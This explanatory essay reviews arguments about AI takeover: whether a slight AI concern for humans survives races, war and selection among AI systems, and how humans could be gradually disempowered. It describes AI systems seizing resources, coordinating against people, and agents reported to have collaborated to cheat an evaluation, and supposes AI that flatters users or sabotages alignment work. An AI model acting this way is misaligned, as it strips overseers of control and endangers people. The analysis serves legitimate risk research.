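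AI systems like these are possible. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* makes a related comparison with hunger. Evolution made people care a lot about food, but food is now fairly cheap, and someone who has eaten has no need to lie or steal for it. Developers could similarly try to give AI systems the things they want that are easy to provide, so that they don't have to misbehave to get them. The essay acknowledges that meeting people's basic needs can make a regime less stable if they fundamentally oppose it. The comparison also has another limit, because people who have eaten enough go on to want other things, and some of those wants have no natural end.

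Christiano expected a little kindness from AI systems because he thought an AI with many messy motives would probably have some that were kind. By the same reasoning, it would probably have some that could never be satisfied. Even if 999 of its motives were modest, one insatiable motive could make it want every galaxy. Someone who relies on messy motives to explain why AI systems would spare humans therefore can't easily assume that all the systems' desires are modest.

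Even if most AI systems were content with little, some might not be. A commenter on Nesov's essay argued that those content with little would be unlikely to make the rest limit themselves, and that the rest would outgrow them. Greenblatt similarly argues that if several AI systems had some power and only a few wanted rapid industrial expansion, it would still happen unless the others coordinated with them or fought them.

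Another commenter replied that ruthlessness doesn't always win. The head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a warlord or a mid-level drug dealer, and controls far more. The first commenter attributed this to states and laws, which reward people for restraint, and agreed that everyone's chances would be much better if AI systems formed a "decent society". The objection still holds in a weaker form, because restraint among AI systems would probably need institutions to enforce it, although greed is not an inevitable result of intelligence.

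Those institutions would have to restrain humans as well. Anyone with an AGI and a spacecraft could start the expansion that the AI systems had agreed to prevent, so contented AI systems would have much the same reason as greedy ones to control people. Most galaxies might then remain unused, and people would still need permission to settle them.

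## Would competition between AI systems remove small amounts of concern?

Keeping humans alive would take only a few trillionths of the resources AI systems could reach if they acted as one group. If they were rivals, an AI that slowed down to protect people could lose far more, because the others would claim the resources it left unclaimed. Nesov expects a great many AI systems, so any small concern for humans would have to influence them while they competed.

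### Slowing down in a race

Suppose two AI systems control equal amounts of industry, and each doubles its output in a time *T*. One pauses for a time *d* to move people somewhere safe, while the other keeps growing. Afterwards, the ratio of the first AI's industry to its rival's is

2^(−*d*/*T*)

If both then grow at the same rate, the first AI never catches up. The table shows how far behind it would be.

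| Doubling time | Gap after a day's pause (per cent) | Gap after a month's pause (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2 | 6 |
| One month | 2 | 50 |
| One week | 9 | 95 |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because industry that doubled every week could also build shelters faster. How far an AI falls behind depends only on the ratio of *d* to *T*. If moving everyone always took a third of a doubling time, the AI that did it would fall about 21 per cent behind, however fast industry grew.

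Suppose the two AI systems later divide everything in proportion to their industry. If industry doubles every month, an AI that pauses for a month gets a third instead of half. If it doubles every year, that AI gets 48.6 per cent, a loss of about 3 per cent of its share. Nearly all of that goes to its rival, and the two together still lose only a few trillionths, billions of times less than the AI that paused. If that AI were willing to give up at most a billionth of its share for humans, and industry doubled every year, it could pause for only about a tenth of a second.

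Looking after people without pausing is much easier for a competitor. If an AI spends a share *s* of its output on people and reinvests the rest, it completes only 1 − *s* doublings for each of its rival's. After the rival has doubled *n* times, the ratio between them is

2^(−*sn*)

An AI that spent a millionth of its output on people would be only 0.007 per cent smaller after 100 doublings than a rival that spent nothing on them. If it spent 1 per cent, it would be half its rival's size. For scale, about 44 doublings would take industry from humanity's present energy use to the whole output of the sun.

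People's needs would not grow with the AI's industry, so the share spent on them would shrink. If an AI started by spending 1 per cent of its output on people and never increased the amount, it would end up only about 1 per cent smaller than a rival that spent nothing on them. Most of that loss would come in the first few doublings of output, so supporting eight billion people would be hardest for a competitor while AI industry was still about the size of today's economy.

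The model assumes that unclaimed resources go to whoever grows fastest. If the two AIs had agreed on borders, the first AI would lose only the galaxies that moved out of reach during a pause. A delay would also matter less once both were spreading through space in different directions. An AI that set off a month late at nearly the speed of light would be one light-month behind, which is tiny compared with the distances between galaxies. Competition would be most intense near the Earth and in the early years, when people would most need protection.

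### War between AI systems

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover is conflict between powerful AI systems. An AI at war might have to build as fast as possible, or seize resources that people depend on, to avoid defeat. He points out that AI systems as a whole gain almost nothing in the long run by developing a few days sooner, but one that is a few days ahead of the others could gain a much larger share. He thinks an AI's complete indifference to people is a less likely cause of their deaths.

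In the peaceful race, an AI that fell 6 per cent behind still got nearly half of everything. In a war, the slightly weaker side might lose everything, so an AI fighting an opponent of similar strength can't risk indulging its minor preferences.

Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect long fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage, which would end such fights quickly. If Soares is right, the winner would soon have no rivals, and sparing people would again take only a few trillionths of its resources. The decisive advantage that the classic argument for extinction relies on would therefore make it easier for a slight concern to save people.

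In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt lists an industrial race as one of three reasons a small motivation to keep humans alive might fail, alongside impatience and neglect. He thinks this applies only if the AI systems can't coordinate and any single AI that protected people would lose a substantial fraction of its resources by doing so. The second condition would hold if protecting people meant pausing industrial growth for a large part of a doubling time. It might not hold if an AI could build shelters as a side project while the rest of its industry kept growing.

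Greenblatt puts the probability of the three reasons together at about 20 per cent, but lowers this to perhaps 15 per cent because some AI systems might care enough to accept larger losses. These are guesses, and Christiano evidently worries more about conflict in particular.

An AI that paused its own factories to spare humans might also save no one, because a rival could keep expanding and boil the oceans. To protect people, the first AI would have to shelter them from the rival's industry or fight to stop the rival. Greenblatt adds that the more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely one of them would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for instance with a pandemic. The others might be unable to prevent this even if nearly all of them wanted humans to live.

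### Natural selection among AI systems

Even if concern for humans survived one race, it might disappear over many generations of AI. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, and that it usually produces selfish behaviour. By selfish he means that the behaviour helps an AI's own information to spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He compares this with lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals. Killing them makes the mothers mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

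The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all of them:

- Variation: companies, armies and individuals will want different AI systems for different jobs.
- Retention: each new system will resemble earlier ones, because developers reuse code, data and training methods.
- Differences in fitness: some systems will spread further than others, because they are more useful or merely seem to be.

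Hendrycks gives the example of two AI systems, one told never to break the law and the other told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can and a few things the first can't, so it will tend to perform better, and competitors will copy it. Evolution could also happen very fast, since Hendrycks thinks millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime.

One participant in a discussion of the debate between Christiano and Soares applied this reasoning to AI systems that care slightly about humans. AI systems would differ in how much they cared about people and in how careful they were about building successors. The systems best at seizing resources, and at building successors that did the same, would multiply. After many generations, AI systems as a whole would have whatever values had been most competitive early on, and tiny amounts of concern would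 be especially likely to gradually disappear.

How quickly would selection do this? Hendrycks mentions the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. It can be written

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*) ÷ w̄

Here *z* is the share of its output that an AI spends on humans (the trait), and *w* is how much its industry grows in one generation (its fitness). A bar marks an average. The first term measures selection, which depends on how strongly spending on humans is associated with slower growth. The second measures changes between an AI and its successors, including value drift.

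Careless copying would be a much greater threat to small amounts of concern than competition from AI systems that lack it. Suppose half of all AI systems spend nothing on humans and the other half spend two millionths of their output, so that the average is one millionth. If each generation is one doubling, competition reduces the average by less than a millionth of its value per generation, and by about 0.007 per cent over 100 generations. If instead each AI builds a successor with only 99 per cent as much concern as its own, the average falls by 63 per cent over 100 generations, even without competition.

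Christiano had similarly called the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness trivial in his debate with Soares. He thought that whether an AI had any kindness would depend on the quirks of its mind and training. His point applies to kindness that uses a small, steady share of an AI's resources. The law-abiding AI in Hendrycks's example follows an absolute rule, which could put it at a serious disadvantage whenever breaking the rule would win a contest. An AI that refused ever to harm people might have the same disadvantage.

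Selection would act more strongly against AI systems that paused. If systems holding half of all industry stopped for a month while the rest doubled, the paused systems would hold a third afterwards. But they would still exist, and if the pause had worked, people would be safe. The greater danger is that AI systems with only minimal concern would refuse to pause, because they would lose far more than they were willing to give up. Competition would then keep them from acting on their concern, even though they still had it.

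In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI will evolve in much the same way as wild animals. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but these are minimum requirements, and processes that meet them can be more or less Darwinian. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit small, undirected changes from one or two parents. AI developers, by contrast, copy good ideas from competitors, replace whole designs at once, and can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich think this is more like domesticating animals, where breeders also decide which animals reproduce but may choose the docile ones.

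Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AI systems reproduced and competed without human supervision, which they call "going feral". After a takeover, humans would no longer supervise AI systems, so the comparison with domestication would apply only if the systems chose their own successors carefully. Boudry and Friederich allow that self-improving AI systems might one day direct this process as engineers do now. An AI that selected successors for loyalty to its own goals would pass on either a small concern for humans or indifference to them, whichever it had.

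Their paper sets aside instrumental convergence, which would give AI systems reasons to seek power even without natural selection. Boudry disputes that argument too in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), saying it relies on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

An AI could also keep up with its rivals by postponing whatever it valued. A thought experiment from 2012 describes two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. One wants to create happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. The first can behave like the second until its probes reach the most distant galaxies, and then start creating happy lives. Its probes would need extra instructions, which might slow them by a trillionth. On a journey of 10 billion light years, they would fall a hundredth of a light year behind. The expansion of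 space limits how far anyone can travel, so selection for faster spreading has only a limited time to work. Without that limit, even this small difference would eventually decide who got nearly everything.

An AI that waited until the race was over to help humans could preserve its values, but people alive today would need help during the expansion and would die without it. If the AI acted quickly, it might scan some brains or store genetic data, and bring humanity back later. Fierce competition would therefore push AI systems with a slight, patient concern for humans towards the future that Nesov imagined for an especially stingy superintelligence.

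### Could AI systems agree to slow down?

If every AI paused together, none would fall behind. The table shows the share of all resources that two rivals, A and B, would each end up with, again assuming that output doubles monthly and that a pause lasts a month.

| | B pauses | B keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 1/2, B: 1/2 | A: 1/3, B: 2/3 |
| A keeps growing | A: 2/3, B: 1/3 | A: 1/2, B: 1/2 |

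If A and B both have minimal concern for humans, they face a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets more by continuing to grow, whatever the other does. But both would rather pause together than have neither pause, because they would save humanity and lose only a few trillionths of their resources.

A slight concern for humans would be a poor reason for A to risk pausing. If A paused and B cheated, A would lose a sixth of all resources. An AI that valued human survival a billionth as much as its own half of the resources should accept the agreement only if the chance of cheating was less than about 3 in a billion.

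AI systems would have better reasons to cooperate for their own sake, because a war could destroy much of what they were fighting over. If they agreed to divide the galaxies in fixed proportions, an AI that paused would no longer lose anything to its rivals. People's survival might then depend on that agreement.

Such a treaty would also reduce the number of AI systems that needed to care. Without it, one AI that refused to slow down might be enough to ruin the Earth. Under the treaty, an AI with a tenth of all resources could compensate every other AI for a month's delay by giving up roughly 70 to 170 trillionths of what it owned. That is within the range of minimal concern, so one AI that cared slightly might be enough to save the people on Earth.

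Rival AI systems might trust one another's promises if they could examine one another's code, as Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to do. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) suggests that parties with different values could jointly design AI systems whose goal is to uphold a compromise, and give them enough military power to enforce it. The paper proposes this for humans and human institutions, but rival AI systems could do it too. They would need to know how to build an AI that reliably has the goal they chose, and each would have to check that the others had not hidden a different goal in it.

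Hendrycks acknowledges that coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent competition and so stop natural selection. The participant who thought competition would gradually remove tiny amounts of concern also expected superintelligences to learn to coordinate eventually, because wasting shared resources in a race would be foolish. But many generations of AI might compete before any could coordinate, and the concern might be gone by then.

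There is some evidence that current AI agents can cooperate without anyone arranging it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research found that agents running separately had worked together to cheat an evaluation. But those agents shared a goal, whereas AI systems dividing the galaxies would have opposing interests and strong motives to break their promises.

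### Would the concern last?

Even after the expansion had slowed, people would depend on AI systems continuing to care about them. If the chance that the systems stopped caring were one in a million each year, the chance that they still cared would fall to one in two after about 700,000 years. Nesov imagines people living for trillions of years. For the concern to have a one in two chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be roughly a million times smaller.

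*AGI and Lock-in* argues that such stability is possible. Its main claim is that AGI would let an institution preserve detailed goals and pursue them competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Storing the goals is the easiest part. An institution could store entire minds, including AI systems that had learned exactly what its founders meant, and consult them about each new situation. Keeping several copies and using the majority version would correct random errors. If each copy independently had a 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong, the majority of 11 copies would be wrong less than once in two billion cases. Keeping copies in different places would protect the goals against earthquakes and other local disasters.

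An AI's goals can change even if its storage is perfect and all its hardware works correctly. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and if its values are tangled up with its other habits of thought, as human values seem to be, learning could alter them. The concepts that define a goal might also shift. For example, an AI that wanted humans to survive could revise its idea of what counts as a human.

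*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards. The institution could frequently restore its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, describe the situation differently to each, and compare their judgements. Less experienced systems could supervise those that had learned more. As a last resort, the institution could forbid lines of thought that tended to change its systems' values, which might mean ending all progress in philosophy.

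The essay is more confident about storing goals than about preventing drift, but it still argues that an institution could probably eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. It concludes that a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible, leaving aside a collision with alien civilisations. It does not estimate how likely anyone is to build such a society, and it explicitly leaves open whether stable institutions could exist after an AI takeover.

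A tiny concern for humans might be particularly hard to protect this way. Tests would be most likely to catch changes that affected an AI's behaviour often or disastrously, whereas such a small concern would affect very few of its decisions. An AI could lose it without any visible change in how it ran its factories. AI systems would also have little reason to check for a concern on which they would spend only a billionth of their resources.

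The essay's safeguards would also be difficult to maintain in a race. The essay assumes an institution that already dominates the world militarily and economically, and can therefore use slow, inefficient methods to keep its AI systems loyal. A competitor would have to divert resources from growth to resets, duplicate systems and supervisors. If these took only 1 per cent of its output, it would be half the size of a rival without them after 100 doublings. Protecting a concern for humans could therefore handicap an AI far more than the concern itself. However, the AI's other goals would need the same protection, so if it took precautions for their sake, it might need few extra resources to preserve its concern for humans.

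Values might also stop changing without deliberate effort. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that this could happen once all the major technologies exist, decision-makers no longer die of old age, and AI systems are equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals. It also points out that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. AI systems that still cared slightly about humans at that point could keep caring for as long as usable energy lasted. If they had already stopped caring, the same stability would make them very unlikely to start again.

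## Could humans lose power without any AI seizing it?

People could also lose power long before AI systems were competing over galaxies. Companies, governments and individuals that let AI do more of their work might outcompete those that did not, until people had little influence over anything. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen through small improvements in AI, without a sudden jump in capability or any AI plotting against anyone. They think the loss could become irreversible and might end in extinction.

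Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people at all, even if sometimes badly. One is that people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that they all depend on human work and thought, so one that treats people badly enough eventually breaks down. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that could do nearly everything people do would end that dependence. It would also weaken deliberate control, since a strike is useless if something else can do the strikers' jobs.

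### Economies, cultures and states

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Most people get their money by working and spend it on what they want, which gives companies a reason to produce those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved into others. If AI could do those too, the share of income going to workers would fall towards zero, and more and more production might serve the AI-run part of the economy, for instance by building computers. Rising pay would not show that workers were safe, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks.

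Companies would have several reasons to keep delegating work to AI. An AI can work without rest, and a company can make more copies as soon as it has the computers to run them. Employers pay social security contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few such duties for AI. Few people would want to spend years training for a job that AI may soon do, and the resulting shortage of trained workers would make companies need AI more.

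In culture, humans have been protected because ideas needed people to spread them. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to lose them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems wrote most of what people read, and increasingly wrote for one another, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes displayed in early 2023. Users published their conversations with it, the text ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it is an early case of a cultural pattern that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

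States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues credit this need with much of the growth of public education and political rights, including in South Korea and Taiwan, which were once autocracies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could supply the tax revenue, staff the security services and predict protests.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, went further in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He expects people without jobs to have little leverage except activism. He thinks that if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had time to protest all day, governments would either collapse or have to restrict the freedom to protest. He also thinks governments would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work.

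The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other natural wealth rather than taxes on their citizens. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which illustrate powerlessness better than poverty, because their rulers have used oil money to keep citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say. Norway also earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, but it was one before it found any. The order may therefore matter, and *Token Taxes* accordingly calls for governments to pass laws taxing AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

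Kulveit and colleagues think these systems could make one another worse just as easily as they could correct one another. For example, if a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, that solves the economic problem but leaves people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from automation can also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Duvenaud adds that if everyone lives on payments from a fixed budget, each person has a reason to argue that someone else's way of life deserves less money.

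### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Humans could lose power even if every AI did exactly what its user asked. Suppose each company tells its AI to maximise profits, and each AI does so. A company that keeps people checking every decision will lose business to one that does not. Nobody has chosen what the economy as a whole ends up doing, even though every owner got what they asked for.

In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the argument needs an extra premise, that AI systems will increasingly act without any owner controlling them because this is more efficient. The economist Tyler Cowen had doubted that AI systems would collude against people and asked when humans had ever been in control. Mowshowitz replied that no single body had been in control, but human decisions taken together had largely determined what happened. He also argued that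 people could lose their influence without AI systems colluding. To keep it, people would have to act together, which he expects to be much harder than agreeing not to build such systems.

People might lose influence over their work while still appearing to do it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams were more efficient than people working without AI, but their output reflected human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want even with a person still signing it off.

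*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes something similar in government, where rulers formally stay in charge but an automated administration makes the decisions. Its example is Australia's automated system for recovering welfare debts, which required recipients to disprove the debts it calculated. Complaints that would have overwhelmed human officials did not reach the cabinet, and a disastrous policy continued for longer than it otherwise could have. The case also counts against the more pessimistic conclusion, because people outside the system still had the power to expose it, and a Royal Commission eventually investigated.

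### Would human owners keep their wealth?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed critique of the argument, finds the economic part unconvincing because somebody will presumably own the AI systems. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, companies can run so many copies that competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the computers. Governments could also tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. Humans would still own the wealth, though a small number of them might own nearly all of it.

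When Wiblin raised this objection, Duvenaud answered with the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the new entrepreneurs. They still missed out on most of the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

The comparison shows how owners can lose influence without anyone robbing them. Suppose a group begins with all the wealth, its holdings grow at a yearly rate *h*, and total wealth grows at a faster rate *g* because new wealth arises elsewhere. After *t* years the group's share is

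((1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *g*))ᵗ

If *h* is 20 per cent and *g* is 30 per cent, then after 50 years the group is about 9,000 times richer and owns about 2 per cent of everything. If those rates could continue for 260 years, it would own a billionth. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of outcome relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but no longer direct the economy.

But other people owned the new wealth in England. Industrialists gained the influence that aristocrats lost, so humanity as a whole lost none. The comparison supports a conclusion about all humans only if AI systems come to hold wealth themselves, or to control wealth that nominally belongs to people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that there is no reason why competition should bring that about, since an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, never check on it, and still keep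 the profits.

Humans could lose power without any AI seizing it, for example if AI systems kept trading without human oversight. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal study, points out that an AI combined with automated payments and self-executing contracts could do this indefinitely, and it devotes a section to systems whose owners nobody can trace. Most AI systems may never be like this. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers AI agents that act through companies with human owners, and notes that an owner would be unlikely to let the company's assets be spent on the AI's own whims. That holds as long as the owner can tell those whims from sound business decisions.

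A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied to the critique by arguing that people can still own something but lose the power to decide what happens to it over time. Britain still collects taxes in the monarch's name. Centuries ago the monarch had a large say in what those taxes were and could spend the revenue, but today the monarch has almost no say. A commenter objected that the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent takeover followed by a series of prudent surrenders than a subtle drift. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II, and later monarchs gave up their remaining power partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI.

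Asset owners need a state willing to enforce their claims. That is already true, but workers who lose their savings can earn more, while people who live entirely on investments cannot. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that if an AI economy and a human one competed for energy, land and minerals, sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and take all physical capital. Redistribution would then be irrelevant, and the paper's analysis of taxes and payments assumes that this does not happen. Property law would protect human owners from being outbid or cheated, but not from AI systems strong enough to disregard the law.

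Even if the law held, most people might own very little. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country in which foreigners own the AI and collect a rent, meaning profit from their power to set prices. The rent starts at about an eighth of output. If their pricing power grows, the rent rises to a quarter or more of output, and the foreign-owned share of the country's capital heads towards 100 per cent. A tax on the rent can counter this, although output falls to about 78 per cent of the untaxed level if the owners respond by supplying less AI. In this model, people lose their wealth to other people rather than to AI systems.

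### Would people notice in time?

The main criticism of the argument is that well-informed people would not let humanity lose power this way. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a few dozen people will probably control the leading countries and AI companies. If developers have solved alignment, these people can have truthful, superintelligent advisers who warn them if they are about to lose power. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them do so. They would also have time to respond, because the danger would develop gradually and visibly. The author guesses that a future in which aligned AI disempowers everyone is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

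The critique also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so a government advised by AI that was more capable and had better motives might serve its citizens better. Relying on such advice need not mean losing control, just as someone who hires a good lawyer still controls the case.

Several *Gradual Disempowerment* coauthors replied, and their best point was about whom the AI systems would be aligned with. A government's AI might serve the government as an institution, in which case ministers would increasingly approve decisions they had no real part in making. Or it might serve one person, such as the president, which would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Officials and citizens would resist that. Another coauthor thought leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI does as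 it pleases. Leaders who refused might lose to those who accepted. Even leaders who wanted to cooperate could fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

These replies help explain how ordinary citizens could lose their influence. They are less convincing about presidents and the owners of AI companies, who could ask an aligned AI how to avoid becoming figureheads and would have every reason to listen to the answer. If alignment works well, power therefore seems more likely to become concentrated in a few people than to be lost by humans altogether. Some humans would still control humanity's future, but that might mean little to the billions who did not.

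The argument is stronger if alignment works only moderately well. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* tries to construct the most plausible version and reports that it is more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading companies in several parts of the world sell AI that is subtly addictive and flattering. People come to think it is fine for AI systems to spend some resources on their own projects, and choose advisers that play down where this is leading. A minority keeps using truthful AI, but its members start fewer companies and their share of the economy shrinks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that such partial alignment probably would not last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either solve it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

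Ordinary people might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for considering only feedback that makes things worse, and for treating people as onlookers. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 for limits on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects the European Union, the United States and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide loss of human power less likely.

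Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect AI surveillance to blunt it, and they warn that if some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be those that don't. Much depends on timing, because workers who organise while employers still need them can win protections that they couldn't win ten years later. Jedlička thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could set off a major social conflict before it arrives.

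### What models and figures can show

Recent formal models suggest that the change might not be gradual. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI improves smoothly, but its effect on jobs depends on how firms combine people and machines. Under one set of conditions, firms employ both and gradually reduce the human share. Under another, each firm is either all human or all machine, and the human firms can disappear suddenly when machine production becomes cheaper. That would leave people much less time to respond to problems as they emerged.

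*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how people lose skills. It assumes that learning requires practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. Under these assumptions, people's abilities collapse and do not recover once AI capability passes about 0.85 on the model's scale. In the model, people who do 20 per cent of tasks without AI keep most of their abilities. The exact threshold deserves little confidence, but the effect is real. The paper cites a study in which endoscopists who had used AI for 12 weeks became 21 per cent worse at detecting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, once they had to work without it.

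That figure shows dependence, not a loss of power. Most people depend on surgeons and electricians without being ruled by them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to restore it. Figures on delegation, such as the share of a company's research that AI leads, don't show that either condition is met. They show who does the work but not whether managers could still understand it, stop it or give it back to people. A company that rates its own AI may also have commercial reasons to make the share look large.

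Kulveit and colleagues suggest more informative measures, including the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. Even these would not show whether the second condition is met, because a society could delegate nearly everything and still be able to take it back. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, and that people may cede authority in military systems before anyone detects the change.

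### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that powerlessness could lead to extinction mainly through rising prices. AI-run businesses might use land, energy and raw materials so productively that people could no longer afford them. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people need once human customers were a tiny part of the market. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whom they quote, puts the chance of extinction through a gradual surrender of control at 50 per cent, and lists pollution, resource depletion and war among the ways it could happen.

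Duvenaud expects a comfortable period first, perhaps a long one, in which nearly everything gets better and cheaper. The danger comes after the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource runs short. In an example he gave Wiblin, a few families live in luxury on an acre of land, and the rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same resources could support millions of more sympathetic virtual beings. People who already owned their acre, unlike tenants, would not have to outbid anyone to keep it, and its rising price would make them richer. They would lose it only if the state taxed it heavily or took it away.

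AI systems with only minimal concern for humans might not support everyone, even in a much larger economy. Suppose that keeping one person alive costs $1,000 a year at today's prices. For eight billion people that is $8 trillion, or about 8 per cent of the world's present output. If AI systems spent a billionth of output on people, they could support everyone only after the economy had become 80 million times larger, which takes about 26 doublings. Even if the economy grew a thousandfold, supporting everyone would take one part in 12,500 of output, or 80,000 times what the AI systems would spend. Until the economy was large enough, people would have to live on their own property, on taxes that they still had the power to impose, or on support from AI systems that cared much more about them.

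After that, even a very small concern for humans would do a lot to keep them alive. Mowshowitz expects humans not to survive for long, and compares them to monkeys, which the checks and balances among humans don't protect. But he says that people keep monkeys alive because many people want to and have enough to spare, and Nesov expects AI systems to take much the same attitude towards humans.

The AI systems would also need the freedom to act on their concern for humans. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to be possible even with obedient AI, and unless its instructions allowed it, an obedient AI running a company for profit would not divert food or land to people just because it mildly preferred them to live. If humans were still giving those instructions, though, they would presumably care far more than slightly about human survival. Everyone would die this way only if people lost control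 of the AI systems and the systems were either indifferent or bound by instructions that nobody could change. If the systems were free and cared slightly, the more likely result would be the permanent disempowerment that Nesov describes.

Duvenaud himself does not think gradual disempowerment will usually run its full course. He told Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not live off a small rent forever. He puts the chance that almost everything he values will be gone by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. But he thinks the most likely path is that people gradually lose some of their influence and then either fail at alignment or face a much faster takeover. By then, they might already have given AI systems control of the factories, police forces and armies they would need to resist.

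## What must be true for disempowerment to be nearly inevitable?

The philosopher Leonard Dung argues for a broader conclusion than Duvenaud does, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He defines disempowerment as any permanent condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future, including extinction, which he considers the most likely form. To illustrate disempowerment without extinction, he points to chimpanzees, whose lives depend on goals that humans choose without regard to what chimpanzees want.

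His argument has five premises:

1. By 2100, humanity will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering it.
2. If humanity is able to build such AI by 2100, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds such AI, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, at least one such AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If a capable AI tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

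The last premise is almost true by definition. Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is capable of beating an ordinary player. The premise could therefore be wrong only about the date. But this definition makes premise 1 more demanding than it looks, because the AI must be able to overcome every defence that people might put up.

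In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research needed to build such AI. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that wanted to. Humanity needs only one of these to work, but they argue that each faces serious difficulties, and that optimists should say which one they are relying on.

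They count more outcomes as survival than Dung does. If AI systems ran the world's governments but left people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives, they would still count humanity as having survived. Some of their survival stories describe permanent disempowerment. In one, AI systems seize the Earth and keep people in a kind of wildlife refuge. In another, people escape to Mars, or live on spaceships that forever flee the machines' growing territory. A survival story can therefore refute the argument for extinction without refuting Dung's conclusion.

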